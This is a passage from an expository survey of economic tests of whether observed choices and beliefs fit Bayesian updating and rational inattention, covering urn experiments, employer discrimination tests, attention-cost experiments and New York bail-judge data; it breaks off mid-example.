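Green and Park study contingent plans, which list what an agent would choose after every possible sequence of observations, including none. Each entry is the action she would take if she had to make her final choice at that point, so packing an umbrella only to keep the option of using it does not count as choosing it. Leaving ties aside, they call a plan consistent if, whenever she would choose the same action after every possible next observation, she also chooses it before making that observation.

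Someone who picks b before a coin toss but a after either result violates the condition. Picking b before the toss, a after heads and c after tails satisfies it. Suppose a pays 3 on heads and nothing on tails, c pays 3 on tails and nothing on heads, and b pays 2 either way. Before a fair toss, b has an expected payoff of 2 and the others 1.5 each, so it makes sense to pick b then, and whichever of a and c pays 3 once the result is known.

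The analyst can apply this test without knowing the agent's utilities or probabilities. But few plans fail it, and people who are not Bayesian can pass. Green and Park show that someone who ignores probabilities and minimises the worst loss she could suffer also passes, provided she is never indifferent. If a has a smaller worst loss than b after heads and after tails, it also has a smaller worst loss before the toss.

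### Where the condition is exact

Green and Park also claimed the converse, that expected utility can explain any consistent plan. They said this holds whatever probabilities the agent gives to the observations, as long as she gives every finite sequence of them a positive probability. Shmaya and Yariv found a counterexample, and Borhani and Green (2016) corrected the theorem in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*.

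Suppose an agent watches a long series of coin tosses and plans to choose b as long as every toss has come up heads, and a from the first tails onwards. The plan is consistent, because after any run of heads the next toss could lead to either action. But if she is sure the coin is fair, she is also sure that tails will eventually come up and that she will then prefer a, so she should prefer a from the start. The plan makes sense only if she thinks the coin may never land tails, for instance because it has two heads.

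To explain every consistent plan, then, the analyst must be free to choose the agent's probabilities as well as her utilities. Borhani and Green prove that, with this freedom, the analyst can explain a plan if and only if it is consistent, when the evidence comes from a planned series of experiments, each with a finite number of mutually exclusive results. The proof starts from any point at which the agent rejects some action a. At least one of the next results must lead to a point where she rejects a again, because otherwise consistency would have required her to choose it already. Repeating this step gives a path along which she never chooses a. The analyst then gives each such path a positive probability, making the paths that start earlier so much likelier that all the later ones together cannot outweigh them. An action has a utility of 1 on a path if she chooses it anywhere from the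 path's starting point onwards, and 0 otherwise. With these probabilities and utilities, the action she chooses at each point has a higher expected utility than any she rejects there.

The condition can fail in both directions when pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose a detective thinks that five people, three guards and two visitors, are equally likely to have stolen a painting. She has time to search either the guards' lockers or the visitors' rooms, and she chooses the lockers, which give her a 3/5 chance of finding it. If evidence narrowed the suspects to one guard and the two visitors, she would choose the rooms instead, with a chance of 2/3. She would switch whichever guard remained, so any of three possible pieces of evidence would change her choice. Her plan violates the condition, but it maximises expected utility at every point.

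If a visitor is guilty, all three pieces of evidence are true, so they cannot be alternative results of a single experiment. Suppose instead that they were the three possible reports of an informant who always clears two innocent guards, choosing at random if all three are innocent. The detective would then have to allow for how the informant chose. The chance that a guard was guilty would still be 3/5, so she should search the lockers whichever report she received.

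A consistent plan can also be impossible to explain. Suppose there are three suspects, and the detective prefers b to c both when the evidence leaves suspects 1 and 3 and when it leaves only suspect 2. Those two cases cover all three suspects, so b must be better than c before she has any evidence. But she also prefers c to b when the evidence leaves suspects 2 and 3 and when it leaves only suspect 1, so c must be better than b. If she chooses some third action before the evidence arrives, the contradiction doesn't violate the consistency condition.

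### When the subject may doubt the experimenter

In a laboratory the experimenter decides what evidence each subject sees, so the evidence seems to be observable again. A typical experiment on updating uses two urns. Two thirds of the balls in urn A are red and the rest are blue, and urn B has the reverse proportions. The experimenter tosses a fair coin to pick an urn, shows the subject one ball from it, and asks how likely she thinks it is that the ball came from urn A. If she believes what she was told about the setup, she should say 67 per cent after a red ball and 33 per cent after a blue one.

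Suppose she says 90 per cent after red and 45 per cent after blue. She would be updating perfectly if she thought that 20 per cent of the balls in urn A were red and only about 2 per cent of those in urn B, even though she seems to overreact to red and underreact to blue. If a subject's answers hardly move from 50 per cent, a belief that the two urns have nearly the same contents would explain it, because she would then learn very little from a ball.

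Any two answers work in this way if one is above her prior and the other is below it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* credits Shmaya and Yariv with the general rule that stated beliefs fit Bayes' rule whenever the prior equals some weighted average of the posteriors with all weights positive. The weights are the probabilities the subject gives the signals.

A subject who starts at 50 per cent and says 80 per cent whichever colour she sees breaks this rule. But Shmaya and Yariv also prove that if the analyst places no limits on what subjects think the experiment is, any behaviour fits Bayesian updating. For example, she may believe that the experimenter doesn't always show a ball, and that the chances of seeing a red ball, a blue ball or no ball are 40, 40 and 20 per cent if the urn is A, and 10, 10 and 80 per cent if it is B. Seeing a ball of either colour is then evidence for A,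 and 80 per cent is the correct answer both times.

The same construction works for any number of questions and states. Let q_i(ω) be the probability of state ω that would explain the subject's answer to question i, and let p(ω) be her prior, which rules out no state. Suppose she thinks that in state ω the experimenter reaches question i with probability

ε q_i(ω) / p(ω).

Bayes' rule multiplies this by p(ω), which gives ε q_i(ω), and dividing by the sum over states gives exactly q_i(ω). If ε is small enough, the probabilities of all the questions add up to less than one in every state, and she can assign the remaining probability to questions that nobody ever asks her. In the example with the 80 per cent answers, ε is 1/4. Choices are no harder to explain than stated beliefs, because for each question the analyst can pick a belief that makes her choice optimal, if one exists.

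Shmaya and Yariv find that updating becomes testable when the experiment restricts what subjects can think, and they suggest doing this by generating the information during the experiment. If the subject watches the experimenter reach into the urn, she knows that she would have seen a ball whichever urn it was. Her answers for the two colours then cover every case, so they must lie on either side of her prior, and saying 80 per cent twice is a mistake. If she makes choices instead of stating probabilities, the analyst can use Green and Park's condition. In either case the analyst needs her responses to both colours, or must assume that different subjects think alike.

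The answers of 90 and 45 per cent still pass, because she may doubt the proportions in the urns. An experimenter could rule them out by asking what she expects to see. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* describes a 2023 paper by Bohren and Hauser that combines people's beliefs with their forecasts of their own future beliefs. Since she now believes 50 per cent, she can answer 90 and 45 per cent only if she expects a red ball one time in nine. If she says that the two colours are equally likely, the average belief she forecasts is 67.5 per cent, and no theory about the urns can reconcile that with her current 50.

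### When the analyst cannot exclude private news

Outside the laboratory, an analyst can rarely list the signals that an agent thought might arrive. Molavi's *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (2021), later retitled *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, shows how much this matters even when the analyst has unrealistically good data. In its setting, many identical agents receive independent signals, and the analyst knows their beliefs before the signals arrive and exactly how often each new belief occurs afterwards.

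Suppose that many investors all think a company has an even chance of success. A month later, a quarter of them put the chance at 80 per cent and the rest are certain of success. Every investor has become more optimistic, which looks like wishful thinking. Molavi explains such beliefs by adding bad news that every investor thought might come but none received. The table gives the probabilities each investor assigned at the start of the month.

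| | news that leads to 80 per cent | news that leads to certainty | bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| failure | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Each row adds up to one half, the investors' prior. An investor who gets the first kind of news puts the chance of success at 0.25/0.3125, or 80 per cent. Every investor thought there was about a 44 per cent chance of bad news, but none received any. They updated correctly given their mistaken beliefs about how news arrives.

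Molavi proves that when there are finitely many states, this kind of explanation is nearly always available. It fails only when an agent gives positive probability to a state she had earlier ruled out. Her prior is an average of her possible posteriors, weighted by the probability she gives each signal, so a signal she expects with probability P can multiply her probability of any state by at most 1/P. To explain a large change of mind, the analyst makes P small and assigns the remaining probability to a signal that never arrives. If her probability of success rises from 50 to 80 per cent, it is multiplied by 1.6, so P can be as large as 0.625, with the other 0.375 on news that would have made her certain of failure.

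Shmaya and Yariv's rule about weighted averages applies when the analyst knows every signal that the agent thinks possible. In Molavi's setting, an unseen signal can always supply the missing part of the average, so the observed posteriors need not lie on both sides of the prior. This still holds if the agents are right about how often companies succeed, if the analyst follows their beliefs for many periods, and even if the analyst sees some of their signals and knows how often those signals occur, as long as the agents may also be receiving private signals.

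Bayesian updating does restrict how beliefs can change when the state can be any number, however large. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, shows that beliefs fit Bayes' rule if the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. This rules out posteriors with heavier tails than the prior. Suppose someone's probabilities for the damage from the next flood fall off as fast as a bell curve, but fall off much more slowly after some news. The ratio of her new probability to her old one then grows without limit as the damage increases, which no signal with positive probability can cause.

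An analyst can learn much more by asking a person for her prior over everything she considers relevant, including the news she might hear. Each piece of news can then only rule out some possibilities and scale up the probabilities of the rest. For example, if an investor starts at 50 per cent and thinks that only the company's success or failure matters, news must either leave her belief at 50 per cent or move it to 0 or 100. A belief of 80 per cent would show that she was not Bayesian or had left something out of her prior.

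### A baker who is wrong for ever

Experience may not correct the investors' view of how news arrives. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, prove that someone can still be wrong after years of data without having begun with a mistaken model or updated badly, because her own choices determine what data she gets.

One of their examples is a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. Suppose a baker sells 100 − 100x loaves a day on average at a price of x dollars, and ignore her costs. Her best price is 50 cents, at which she would sell 50 loaves and take in $25. But she thinks she would sell 150 − 300x loaves, so she charges 25 cents. She expects to sell 75 loaves, and on average she does. She takes in $18.75 a day and believes that at 50 cents she would sell nothing. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium because her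 price is the best one given her belief, and her belief correctly predicts her average sales at that price.

The baker in their model knows that average sales are a straight-line function of price, but she is unsure of the intercept and the slope. She gives every combination some chance, so she doesn't start with a fixed mistake, and she updates by Bayes' rule after each day's sales. But she learns about the slope only on days when her price differs from the average of her past prices, and the amount she learns is roughly proportional to the square of the difference. To find the true slope, she would need these squares to add up to infinity. As her beliefs settle down, her price does too, and the total stays finite.

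*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) covers agents who care only about today's payoff or follow a rule of thumb. For almost all (in a technical sense) smooth rules of this kind, the agent has zero chance of ever learning the true slope.

A patient baker would try other prices to learn from them, but Kaji and colleagues show that for any fixed degree of impatience she still stops too soon. Once her beliefs are nearly settled, a small price change costs her little, but she also learns little from it, and what she learns benefits her only in the future. The value of further experiments eventually becomes too small to justify the price variation she would need. If she starts with enough confidence in beliefs close to a false equilibrium like the one above, she stays near it with probability arbitrarily close to one. More generally, under their regularity conditions,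 she is certain never to learn the true slope, and she knows this in advance. Only an infinitely patient agent would have reason to keep experimenting until she learned it.

The model leaves out many events, such as a price war with another bakery or a new tax, that could force her to vary her prices and so learn the slope of demand. But even an analyst who knows the true demand curve cannot infer from a long run of bad prices that she is irrational.

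### When several people hear the same news

So far the analyst has observed one agent, or many identical ones. Deb and Renou (2021) get a test from observing people who have different preferences but share the same information. The analyst knows neither the preferences nor the information. There are two states and two actions, x and y, and everyone wants to choose x in the first state and y in the second. People may differ in how bad they think each mistake is, so each agent has her own threshold and chooses x when the probability she assigns to the first state is above it.

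Suppose Ann chooses x and Bob chooses y in one period, and Ann chooses y and Bob chooses x in another. Ann's choices mean that the shared probability was above her threshold in the first period and below it in the second, so it fell. By the same reasoning, Bob's choices mean that it rose, so no shared beliefs can explain both people's choices.

Deb and Renou prove that this is the only pattern that such agents cannot produce. If it never occurs, then for any two agents, one of them chooses x in every period in which the other does. The analyst can therefore give lower thresholds to agents who choose x more often. In each period, everyone who chooses x then has a lower threshold than everyone who chooses y, so some probability lies between the two groups' thresholds. For any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, some signal can move a Bayesian from the first to the second. To go from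 50 to 70 per cent, for example, she needs a signal 7/3 times as likely in the first state as in the second.

The analyst has to rule out indifference here too, because a probability that always equalled everyone's threshold would explain any record.

Deb and Renou apply the test to two employers who decide whether to interview each of six applicants, three men and three women. Both employers have the same CVs and reference letters, which the analyst has not seen, and both want to interview only productive people.

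| applicant | employer 1 | employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| man 1 | interviews | interviews |
| man 2 | interviews | rejects |
| man 3 | rejects | rejects |
| woman 1 | rejects | rejects |
| woman 2 | rejects | interviews |
| woman 3 | interviews | interviews |

The employers disagree about man 2 and disagree in the opposite direction about woman 2, so the whole table fails the test, although the men's and women's halves each pass separately. For the men, employer 1 could have a threshold of 40 per cent and employer 2 one of 60, with shared probabilities of 70, 50 and 30 per cent that the three men are productive. For the women, employer 1 must have the higher threshold. If the employers share their beliefs, at least one of them applies different standards to men and women. This is evidence of taste-based discrimination, though it doesn't show which employer is responsible or rule out that one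 of them knew something the other didn't.

The test can also point to statistical discrimination, in which an employer treats a person's sex as a sign of productivity. If the choices about men pass and those about women fail, the employers differ in their beliefs about the women, although they read the same files. If they all share the same prejudice, their choices agree and the test does not detect it.

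The same reasoning can predict votes. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol vote twice on a committee. Ann votes for x both times, Carol for y both times, and Bob for y and then x. Ann's threshold must be the lowest and Carol's the highest, so only four of the eight possible results of a third vote fit the model. Unanimous votes for x and for y are always among them. But if Bob announces that he will vote for y, Carol must vote for y too, so x cannot win.

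### What shared information can and cannot test

The model rules out the forbidden pattern without using Bayes' rule, so the committee's votes would pass the test however its members formed their shared beliefs. Failing the test shows that the members' beliefs or thresholds differ in ways that the model does not allow, but passing it gives no information about how they update.

The test still works under some changes to the assumptions. If there are more than two actions and everyone ranks them in the same order, from the one that suits low probabilities to the one that suits high ones, the forbidden pattern is one agent moving up the order while another moves down. The analyst may also not know whether an agent wants to match the state or do the opposite. For example, an employer might prefer unproductive staff who will never compete for his job. In that case, the analyst can swap x and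 y throughout any agent's record before running the test. With two agents and two actions, only a record containing all four combinations of choices then fails.

Private information weakens the test much more. If each agent can receive unrelated news, the analyst can explain each agent separately, so any record passes. Deb and Renou therefore consider agents whose private news always points in the same direction but may differ in strength. Under this restriction, if the state never changes, the forbidden pattern is a swap between two consecutive periods.

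Suppose that Ann and Bob both have thresholds of 50 per cent. At the first meeting Ann's probability is 60 per cent and Bob's is 40, so she votes for x and he votes for y. Good news raises their probabilities to 70 and 80, and both vote for x. Bad news then lowers the probabilities to 40 and 60, so she votes for y and he votes for x. They have swapped votes, although each piece of news moved their probabilities in the same direction. Without the second meeting, the swap would have required Ann's probability to fall while Bob's rose. The analyst also can no longer rank the agents, because any set of thresholds will fit a record that passes the test.

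If the state can change between periods, every record passes the test, even when the private news always points the same way. Suppose conditions shift so much between meetings that Ann and Bob each start every meeting with a probability of 10 per cent. Good news raises Ann's probability to 60 per cent and Bob's to 30 at one meeting, then Ann's to 30 and Bob's to 60 at the next. They swap votes although they agreed both times that the news was good.

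If the employers also learned different things, for example from interviews with referees, their table would pass the weaker test in the order shown, because man 2 and woman 2 are not next to each other. It would fail if woman 2's file had come straight after man 2's. Deb and Renou think it natural to assume an unchanging state when testing for discrimination, but applicants differ in how productive they are, and whether employers look biased should not depend on the order in which files arrive. The test is more convincing when the employers had the same information.

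An analyst who observes only one agent, and cannot control what information that agent receives, needs a different source of evidence. De Oliveira and Lamba use payoffs that the analyst already knows.

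## 2011 to 2025: testing a single decision from how often each action is taken

Suppose the analyst knows the payoffs and watches an agent make the same decision many times. Each time, the agent may learn something before she acts. The analyst never finds out what she learned, but records her action and the true state.

A simple decision of this kind is a matching task. The state is X or Y, each with probability one half, and the agent chooses x or y. She earns 1 if her action matches the state and nothing otherwise, so she should choose x whenever she thinks X is more likely than Y. Suppose that over 100 days, after receiving her news, she believes the probability of X is 90 per cent on 20 days, 60 per cent on 30 days and 28 per cent on the other 50. She then chooses x on 50 days and y on 50.

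### News as a recommendation

If an adviser hears her news first and tells her only what she would have done with it, "take x" on 50 days and "take y" on the other 50, she learns less than she would from the news itself. When she hears "take x", the chance of X is the average of 90 and 60 per cent, weighted by the number of days, which is 72 per cent. That is still more than half, so she follows the advice and acts every day as she would have with the full news.

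For any payoffs, any information structure can be replaced by recommendations that the agent is willing to follow, without changing how often she takes each action in each state. For each action a, all the signals after which she chooses a are merged into the single message "take a". Since a was at least as good as any other action after each of those signals, it is also at least as good on average across them, and that average is all she needs to consider when she hears the message.

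*Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) explains that this follows from work by Roger Myerson in 1982, Kamenica and Gentzkow in their paper on persuasion, and Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris in 2016. Bergemann and Morris studied games in which each player hears a private recommendation and expects the others to follow theirs. A joint distribution of states and actions is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if every player is willing to follow every recommendation. With only one player, it is a joint distribution that some information could have produced.

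The analyst can therefore treat the agent's actions as recommendations and check whether the agent would have wanted to follow them, without searching through everything the agent might have heard.

### No improving switches

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, turned this idea into a test. Let P(a, ω) be the share of occasions on which the agent took action a and the state was ω. Some information structure explains the record exactly when, for every action a that she took and every alternative b,

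Σ P(a, ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ P(a, ω) u(b, ω),

where both sums run over the states. The left side is what she earned on the occasions when she took a, and the right side is what she would have earned by taking b on all of those occasions. Economists call the condition No Improving Action Switches. The walker with the forecaster satisfies it. On the 40 mornings when she left her umbrella at home she earned 300, and taking it would have earned her 200. On the other 60 mornings she earned 300 by taking it, and leaving it would have earned her 100.

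Now suppose that in the matching task the agent chooses x with probability 0.6 when the state is X and 0.7 when it is Y. Out of 100 days, 50 of each kind, she chooses x on 30 X days and 35 Y days, so the state is X on only 46 per cent of the days when she chooses x. If she had chosen y on all 65 of those days, she would have been right 35 times instead of 30, so her choices could not have been optimal whatever information she had.

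A mistaken prior would not explain her choices. She chooses x more often when the state is Y, so whatever her prior, X is less likely when she chooses x than when she chooses y. If matching X were worth more to her than matching Y, she would choose x at a lower probability of X, but that probability would still have to be higher than when she chooses y. Her choices could make sense if she misunderstood her signals, for example if she took a red light to mean X when it usually meant Y. The test assumes that she knows how her signals relate to the state. Molavi's investors, who all expected bad news that never came, did not know this.

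With only two actions, the test is equivalent to checking that the agent earned at least as much as she would have by always taking the same one. With three or more, it is stricter. In the table that introduced the Wald-Pearce lemma, A paid 4 in state 1, B paid 4 in state 2, and each paid nothing in the other state. Let C pay 3 in both. Suppose that over 50 days of each state the agent takes B on every state 2 day, A on 30 of the state 1 days and C on the remaining 20. She earns 380, and no single action would have earned her more than 300. But she fails the test because she takes C only in state 1, and taking A instead on those 20 days would have earned her 80 rather than 60.

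### When paying attention is costly

An agent often decides how much to learn before acting. A doctor can order another scan, and a shopper can read the small print. Allowing for this doesn't weaken the test of a single decision, because whatever the agent gave up to learn is already gone when she acts, so she should still choose the best action given what she knows.

Costs matter when the analyst compares decisions. In an experiment that Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh published in 2023, 52 people looked at screens of 100 red and blue balls and said whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct answer earned them 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point was a one per cent chance of winning $40. Because points were chances of winning a fixed prize, expected utility was proportional to points, however much a subject disliked risk. Each subject answered 50 questions at each stake. Caplin, Martin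 and colleagues reanalysed the results in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2026).

| points for a correct answer | share correct |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 40 | 71% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 95 | 75% |

Subjects earned 3.34 points per question on average when 5 were at stake. With the accuracy they reached at 40 points, they would have earned 3.56. This makes sense if the extra accuracy took effort worth more than 0.22 points to them. Write K₅ and K₄₀ for the cost of their attention at the two stakes. If they chose their attention well, then

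3.34 − K₅ ≥ 3.56 − K₄₀ and 28.46 − K₄₀ ≥ 26.72 − K₅.

The first inequality means that the lower level of attention was worth choosing at 5 points, and the second that the higher level was worth choosing at 40. Adding them cancels the attention costs and leaves 31.80 ≥ 30.28, which is true. If subjects had been 71 per cent accurate at 5 points and 67 per cent accurate at 40, the sum would have been false, and no attention costs could have explained their behaviour.

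*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) proves the general result. Its condition, No Improving Attention Cycles, requires that the agent could not raise her total utility by moving what she learned in each decision to another decision around a cycle and then acting on it as well as possible. The data satisfy both this condition and No Improving Action Switches exactly when some cost of information, the same in every decision, explains them. The unknown costs cancel around a cycle much as the unknown utilities do in Afriat's inequalities. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that No Improving Attention Cycles is a special case of GARP.

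The same inequalities bound the costs of attention. The attention that subjects in the experiment gave at 40 points must have cost them between 0.22 and 1.74 points more than the attention they gave at 5. Narrowing this range requires data from more reward levels or a stronger theory. *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* (Mensch and Malik, 2024), for example, studies agents whose cost of learning depends only on how it changes their average estimate of a quantity, such as the value of an item at an auction. It replaces the attention condition with a stricter one, so some data fit Caplin and Dean's theory but not this one.

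### When attention has a fixed limit

Another theory holds that people can't improve their accuracy by putting in more effort. In Christopher Sims's 2003 model of rational inattention, for instance, the agent has a fixed capacity for processing information and can choose only where to direct it. More generally, she has a fixed set of ways to learn and uses whichever suits the decision best.

This theory makes a stronger prediction because it has no learning costs that could offset a gain. Any way of learning available to the agent in one decision was available in all of them, so she should never be able to do better in one decision by learning as she did in another. Caplin and colleagues prove that this condition, No Improving Switches, holds exactly when some fixed set of ways to learn explains the data. The subjects who judged the balls fail it, because at 5 points they would have earned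 3.56 instead of 3.34 if they had attended as closely as they did at 40. When two states are equally likely and only the reward for a correct answer changes, the theory requires the same accuracy at every reward level.

Three experiments that vary the stakes give different answers about fixed capacity.

- In the ball experiment, chance is very unlikely to explain the rising accuracy (the p-value is below 0.01). The analysis pools all the subjects, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion. If each person's accuracy had stayed the same at every stake, so would the average.
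- In an experiment published in 2020, people judged whether a picture contained more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes. Fixed capacity again failed, at all four levels of difficulty. Accuracy was slightly lower at 32 points than at 16, which also violates Caplin and Dean's attention condition, though chance could easily explain so small a fall.
- Another 2020 experiment asked 81 people either to count between 38 and 42 dots or to say whether an angle measured 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. They counted more accurately when more was at stake, but they judged angles about equally well whatever the reward.

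A fixed limit may describe only some tasks, since counting more slowly helps but looking at an angle for longer may not. An agent could also behave as if she had a fixed limit because extra effort would have helped too little for her to think it worthwhile. Choices alone do not distinguish between these explanations unless the experimenter raises the stakes enough to make the effort worthwhile.

Caplin, Martin and Marx have also applied the tests to a machine-learning system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They varied the penalties used in training, which serve as the stakes. The system's predictions passed the action and attention conditions but failed the one for fixed capacity.

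### What the theory of learning implies about payoffs

So far the analyst has known the payoffs. If some are unknown, the same inequalities can limit their possible values, and the limits depend on what the analyst assumes about learning. *Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) gives an example with a good, a medium and a bad prize. Let the good prize be worth 1 and the bad one 0.

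In one decision, an agent bets on which of two equally likely states is true, winning the good prize if she is right and the bad one if she is wrong. She bets on each state half the time and is right 80 per cent of the time. In a second decision, she can also take the medium prize for certain. Out of 100 occasions, she bets on state 1 on 25 and is always right. She bets on state 2 on another 25 and is right on 20 of them. She takes the medium prize on the other 50, and state 2 is true on 30 of those.

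When she took the medium prize, a bet on state 2 would have won 60 per cent of the time, so the medium prize must be worth at least 0.6. When she bet on state 2, she won 80 per cent of the time, so it must be worth at most 0.8. Different theories of learning then give different answers:

- If information is costly, any value between 0.6 and 0.8 fits.
- If her capacity is fixed, she could have used what she learned in the first decision to win the good prize 80 per cent of the time in the second. Instead she earned 0.45 from her bets plus half the value of the medium prize, so the medium prize must be worth at least 0.7.
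- If she heard exactly the same news in both decisions, it must be worth 0.8. She bet on state 2 half as often once the medium prize was available, but she was still right 80 per cent of the time. Had she been surer on some occasions than on others, she would have given up the bets she was least sure of, and the rest would have won more often. So she must have been 80 per cent sure each time and found the bet and the medium prize equally good.

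### When nobody records the states

Outside a laboratory, an analyst often knows how often a person takes each action but not what the state was each time. Suppose an agent in the matching task chooses x on 90 per cent of days, and the analyst has no other record. She chooses x only if she thinks X is at least as likely as Y, so the probability of X, averaged over the days when she chooses x, is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. By the same reasoning, its average over the days when she chooses y is between 0 and 0.5. Her prior must equal the average of all her posteriors, so it is

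0.9 × (a number between 0.5 and 1) + 0.1 × (a number between 0 and 0.5).

Her prior probability of X could be anything from 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. If she thinks X and Y equally likely, for example, she might learn on one day in ten that the state is certainly Y, and be about 56 per cent sure of X on the other nine. An analyst who knows that X occurs on only 40 per cent of days, and that she knows this too, can conclude that her choices fail the test.

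The lower limit comes from the same arithmetic as the judge example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper. If the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, her prior probability of guilt must be at least 30 per cent.

Doval and colleagues prove the general version. Each action the agent took has a set of beliefs under which it is optimal. A prior can explain the data if and only if it is an average of one belief from each set, weighted by how often the agent took the corresponding action. Such a prior exists unless the agent took a strictly dominated action, which is optimal under no belief. The analyst must therefore know something about the prior to learn more than the Wald-Pearce lemma already implies.

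The test is much weaker without a record of the states. The agent who chose x with probability 0.6 in state X and 0.7 in state Y chose it on 65 per cent of days overall. An analyst who saw only the 65 per cent, and knew that the states were equally likely, could not tell that the choices were irrational, because the formula allows any prior between 0.325 and 0.825.

With three states, the analyst has to check two kinds of condition. Suppose the states are X, Y and Z, the agent earns 1 for matching her action to the state, and she takes each of the three actions a third of the time. When she chooses x, she must think X has probability at least 1/3, so her prior on X must be at least 1/9, and likewise for Y and Z. The analyst must also compare the states in pairs. The probability of X can exceed that of Y by at most 1 when she chooses x, by at most 0 when she chooses y, and by at most 1/2 when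 she chooses z, since Z must then be at least as likely as X. Averaged over the three actions, the gap can be at most 1/2. A prior of 0.65 on X, 0.12 on Y and 0.23 on Z meets the first condition for every state but fails the second, because her prior on X exceeds her prior on Y by 0.53.

Doval and colleagues show that these two kinds of condition are sufficient when there are at most three states. With more states there can be further conditions, which they write out only for some common types of payoff. Some combination of prior and payoffs can always explain the data, because the agent might be indifferent among all the actions she takes, so they do not ask whether one exists.

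### Deviation rules

Rehbeck (2023), in *Revealed Bayesian expected utility with limited data*, approaches the same problem by asking whether the agent could have followed a better rule. A deviation rule specifies what she does, possibly at random, in place of each action she intended to take. Some information explains the data if and only if no single deviation rule would have raised her expected utility under every information structure that fits the data.

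Suppose the agent who chooses x on 90 days in 100 has a prior of 0.4, so the state is X on 40 days. She must then have chosen x on at least 50 days when the state was Y. The rule "whenever you intend to choose x, choose y" would have gained her at least 10 correct answers, whatever she knew. If her prior is 0.5, she might have chosen x on all 50 X days and on 40 Y days, and the rule would have lost her 10 correct answers. The analyst cannot then rule out that she is rational, because no other rule does better in every case consistent with how often she chose each action.

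Coin tosses matter, as in the Wald-Pearce lemma, because a lottery over other actions can be better than a given action in every state even when no single action is.

When the analyst doesn't know the prior, Rehbeck's method uses linear programming to find the range of priors that fit the data. In special cases, solving a series of persuasion problems like the judge's also gives the limits of that range.

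### New York's bail judges

Real records often fall between these two cases. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, she considers, among other things, whether he will come back to court. The record eventually shows whether he did only if she releases him.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out what we can learn from such records. The judge knows everything in the file and may also learn unrecorded things in the courtroom. She weighs the harm of releasing someone who fails to appear against the harm of detaining someone who would have appeared. Any weights she uses imply a risk threshold, and she should release defendants below it and detain those above it.

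Suppose 50 per cent of the defendants a judge released from one group failed to appear, and at most 30 per cent of those she detained from another group would have. If she detains people above the same risk threshold in both groups and her beliefs are accurate, that threshold must be at least 50 per cent and at most 30 per cent, which is impossible. Information she gained in the courtroom cannot explain this, because good information would have led her to detain the riskier people. Rambachan proves that only such misrankings can contradict the model. The test extends Caplin and Martin's to records in which some outcomes are missing, and it requires two further assumptions.

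The analyst must assume that only certain recorded facts, such as age or the seriousness of the charge, can affect how much the judge minds each kind of error. Other facts, such as whether the defendant has missed court before, may affect only her estimate of the risk. Without this assumption, a different threshold for every kind of defendant could explain almost any pattern of decisions.

The analyst must also be able to limit how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear. Otherwise the judge might have had perfect information and detained only people who would have failed to appear. In New York, cases within a given courtroom and shift go to judges more or less at random, so the analyst can compare judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 20 of them fail to appear. Even if all 10 of the people she detained would also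 have failed to appear, the total is at most 30 in 100. Suppose a stricter judge releases 60 of her 100 and 9 fail to appear. Then at most 21 of the 40 she detained would have failed to appear, or about 53 per cent.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, studied 243,118 cases from November 2008 to November 2013, all decided by the 25 judges with the most cases. Sorting defendants by every recorded fact would have left about four cases in each group. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore trained a statistical model on defendants whom other judges had released and used its predictions to sort defendants into ten levels of risk.

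They ran the test under four assumptions about what could affect the judges' thresholds: nothing in the file, race alone, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. Tested individually, 12 to 14 of the 25 judges failed, but 25 tests should produce some failures by chance. After correcting for this, 5 to 8 judges (20 to 32 per cent) failed, depending on the assumption. The headline finding is therefore that at least 20 per cent of these judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted arrests for new crimes as well as missed court dates, at least 64 per cent failed.

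All of the largest violations involved defendants with especially high or low predicted risk, and most involved black defendants. Where the data were precise enough to tell, the judges underreacted to the difference in risk between the safest and the riskiest defendants. Their decisions about defendants in the middle of the range passed the test. Allowing for differences by race and age, some threshold and some private information could explain all but about 31 per cent of the decisions of the median judge who failed.

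A judge who fails the test may still have predicted correctly if something else affected her thresholds. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the files do not record. If family circumstances made some defendants both more likely to miss court and harder to justify detaining, a judge who released them might look as if she had misjudged the risk. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reforms, so they may not describe how judges decide now.

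Rambachan estimates that using a statistical rule only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk would match the judges who failed the test or do up to 20 per cent better, on a measure that combines missed court dates with detentions. Using the rule for every defendant could do up to 25 per cent worse, depending on how much weight society gives to missed court dates and to detentions. The judges' mistakes therefore do not imply that a computer should make all the decisions.

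## 2019 to 2025: when one sequence of choices can be ruled out

The tests of a single decision rely on frequencies, so the analyst needs data on many similar cases. De Oliveira and Lamba ask what an analyst can rule out after watching one agent take one sequence of actions. The analyst knows the payoff of every sequence in every state, but not the agent's prior or signals.

Her payoff can depend on the whole sequence of choices, so waiting can lower it, as can starting something and giving it up. The state can be a full account of how events will unfold, including tastes she has yet to discover. The important restriction is that what she learns does not depend on what she does.

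### Investing and pulling back

In one example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If she pays for both rounds and conditions turn out to be good, the project returns 4. Otherwise it returns nothing.

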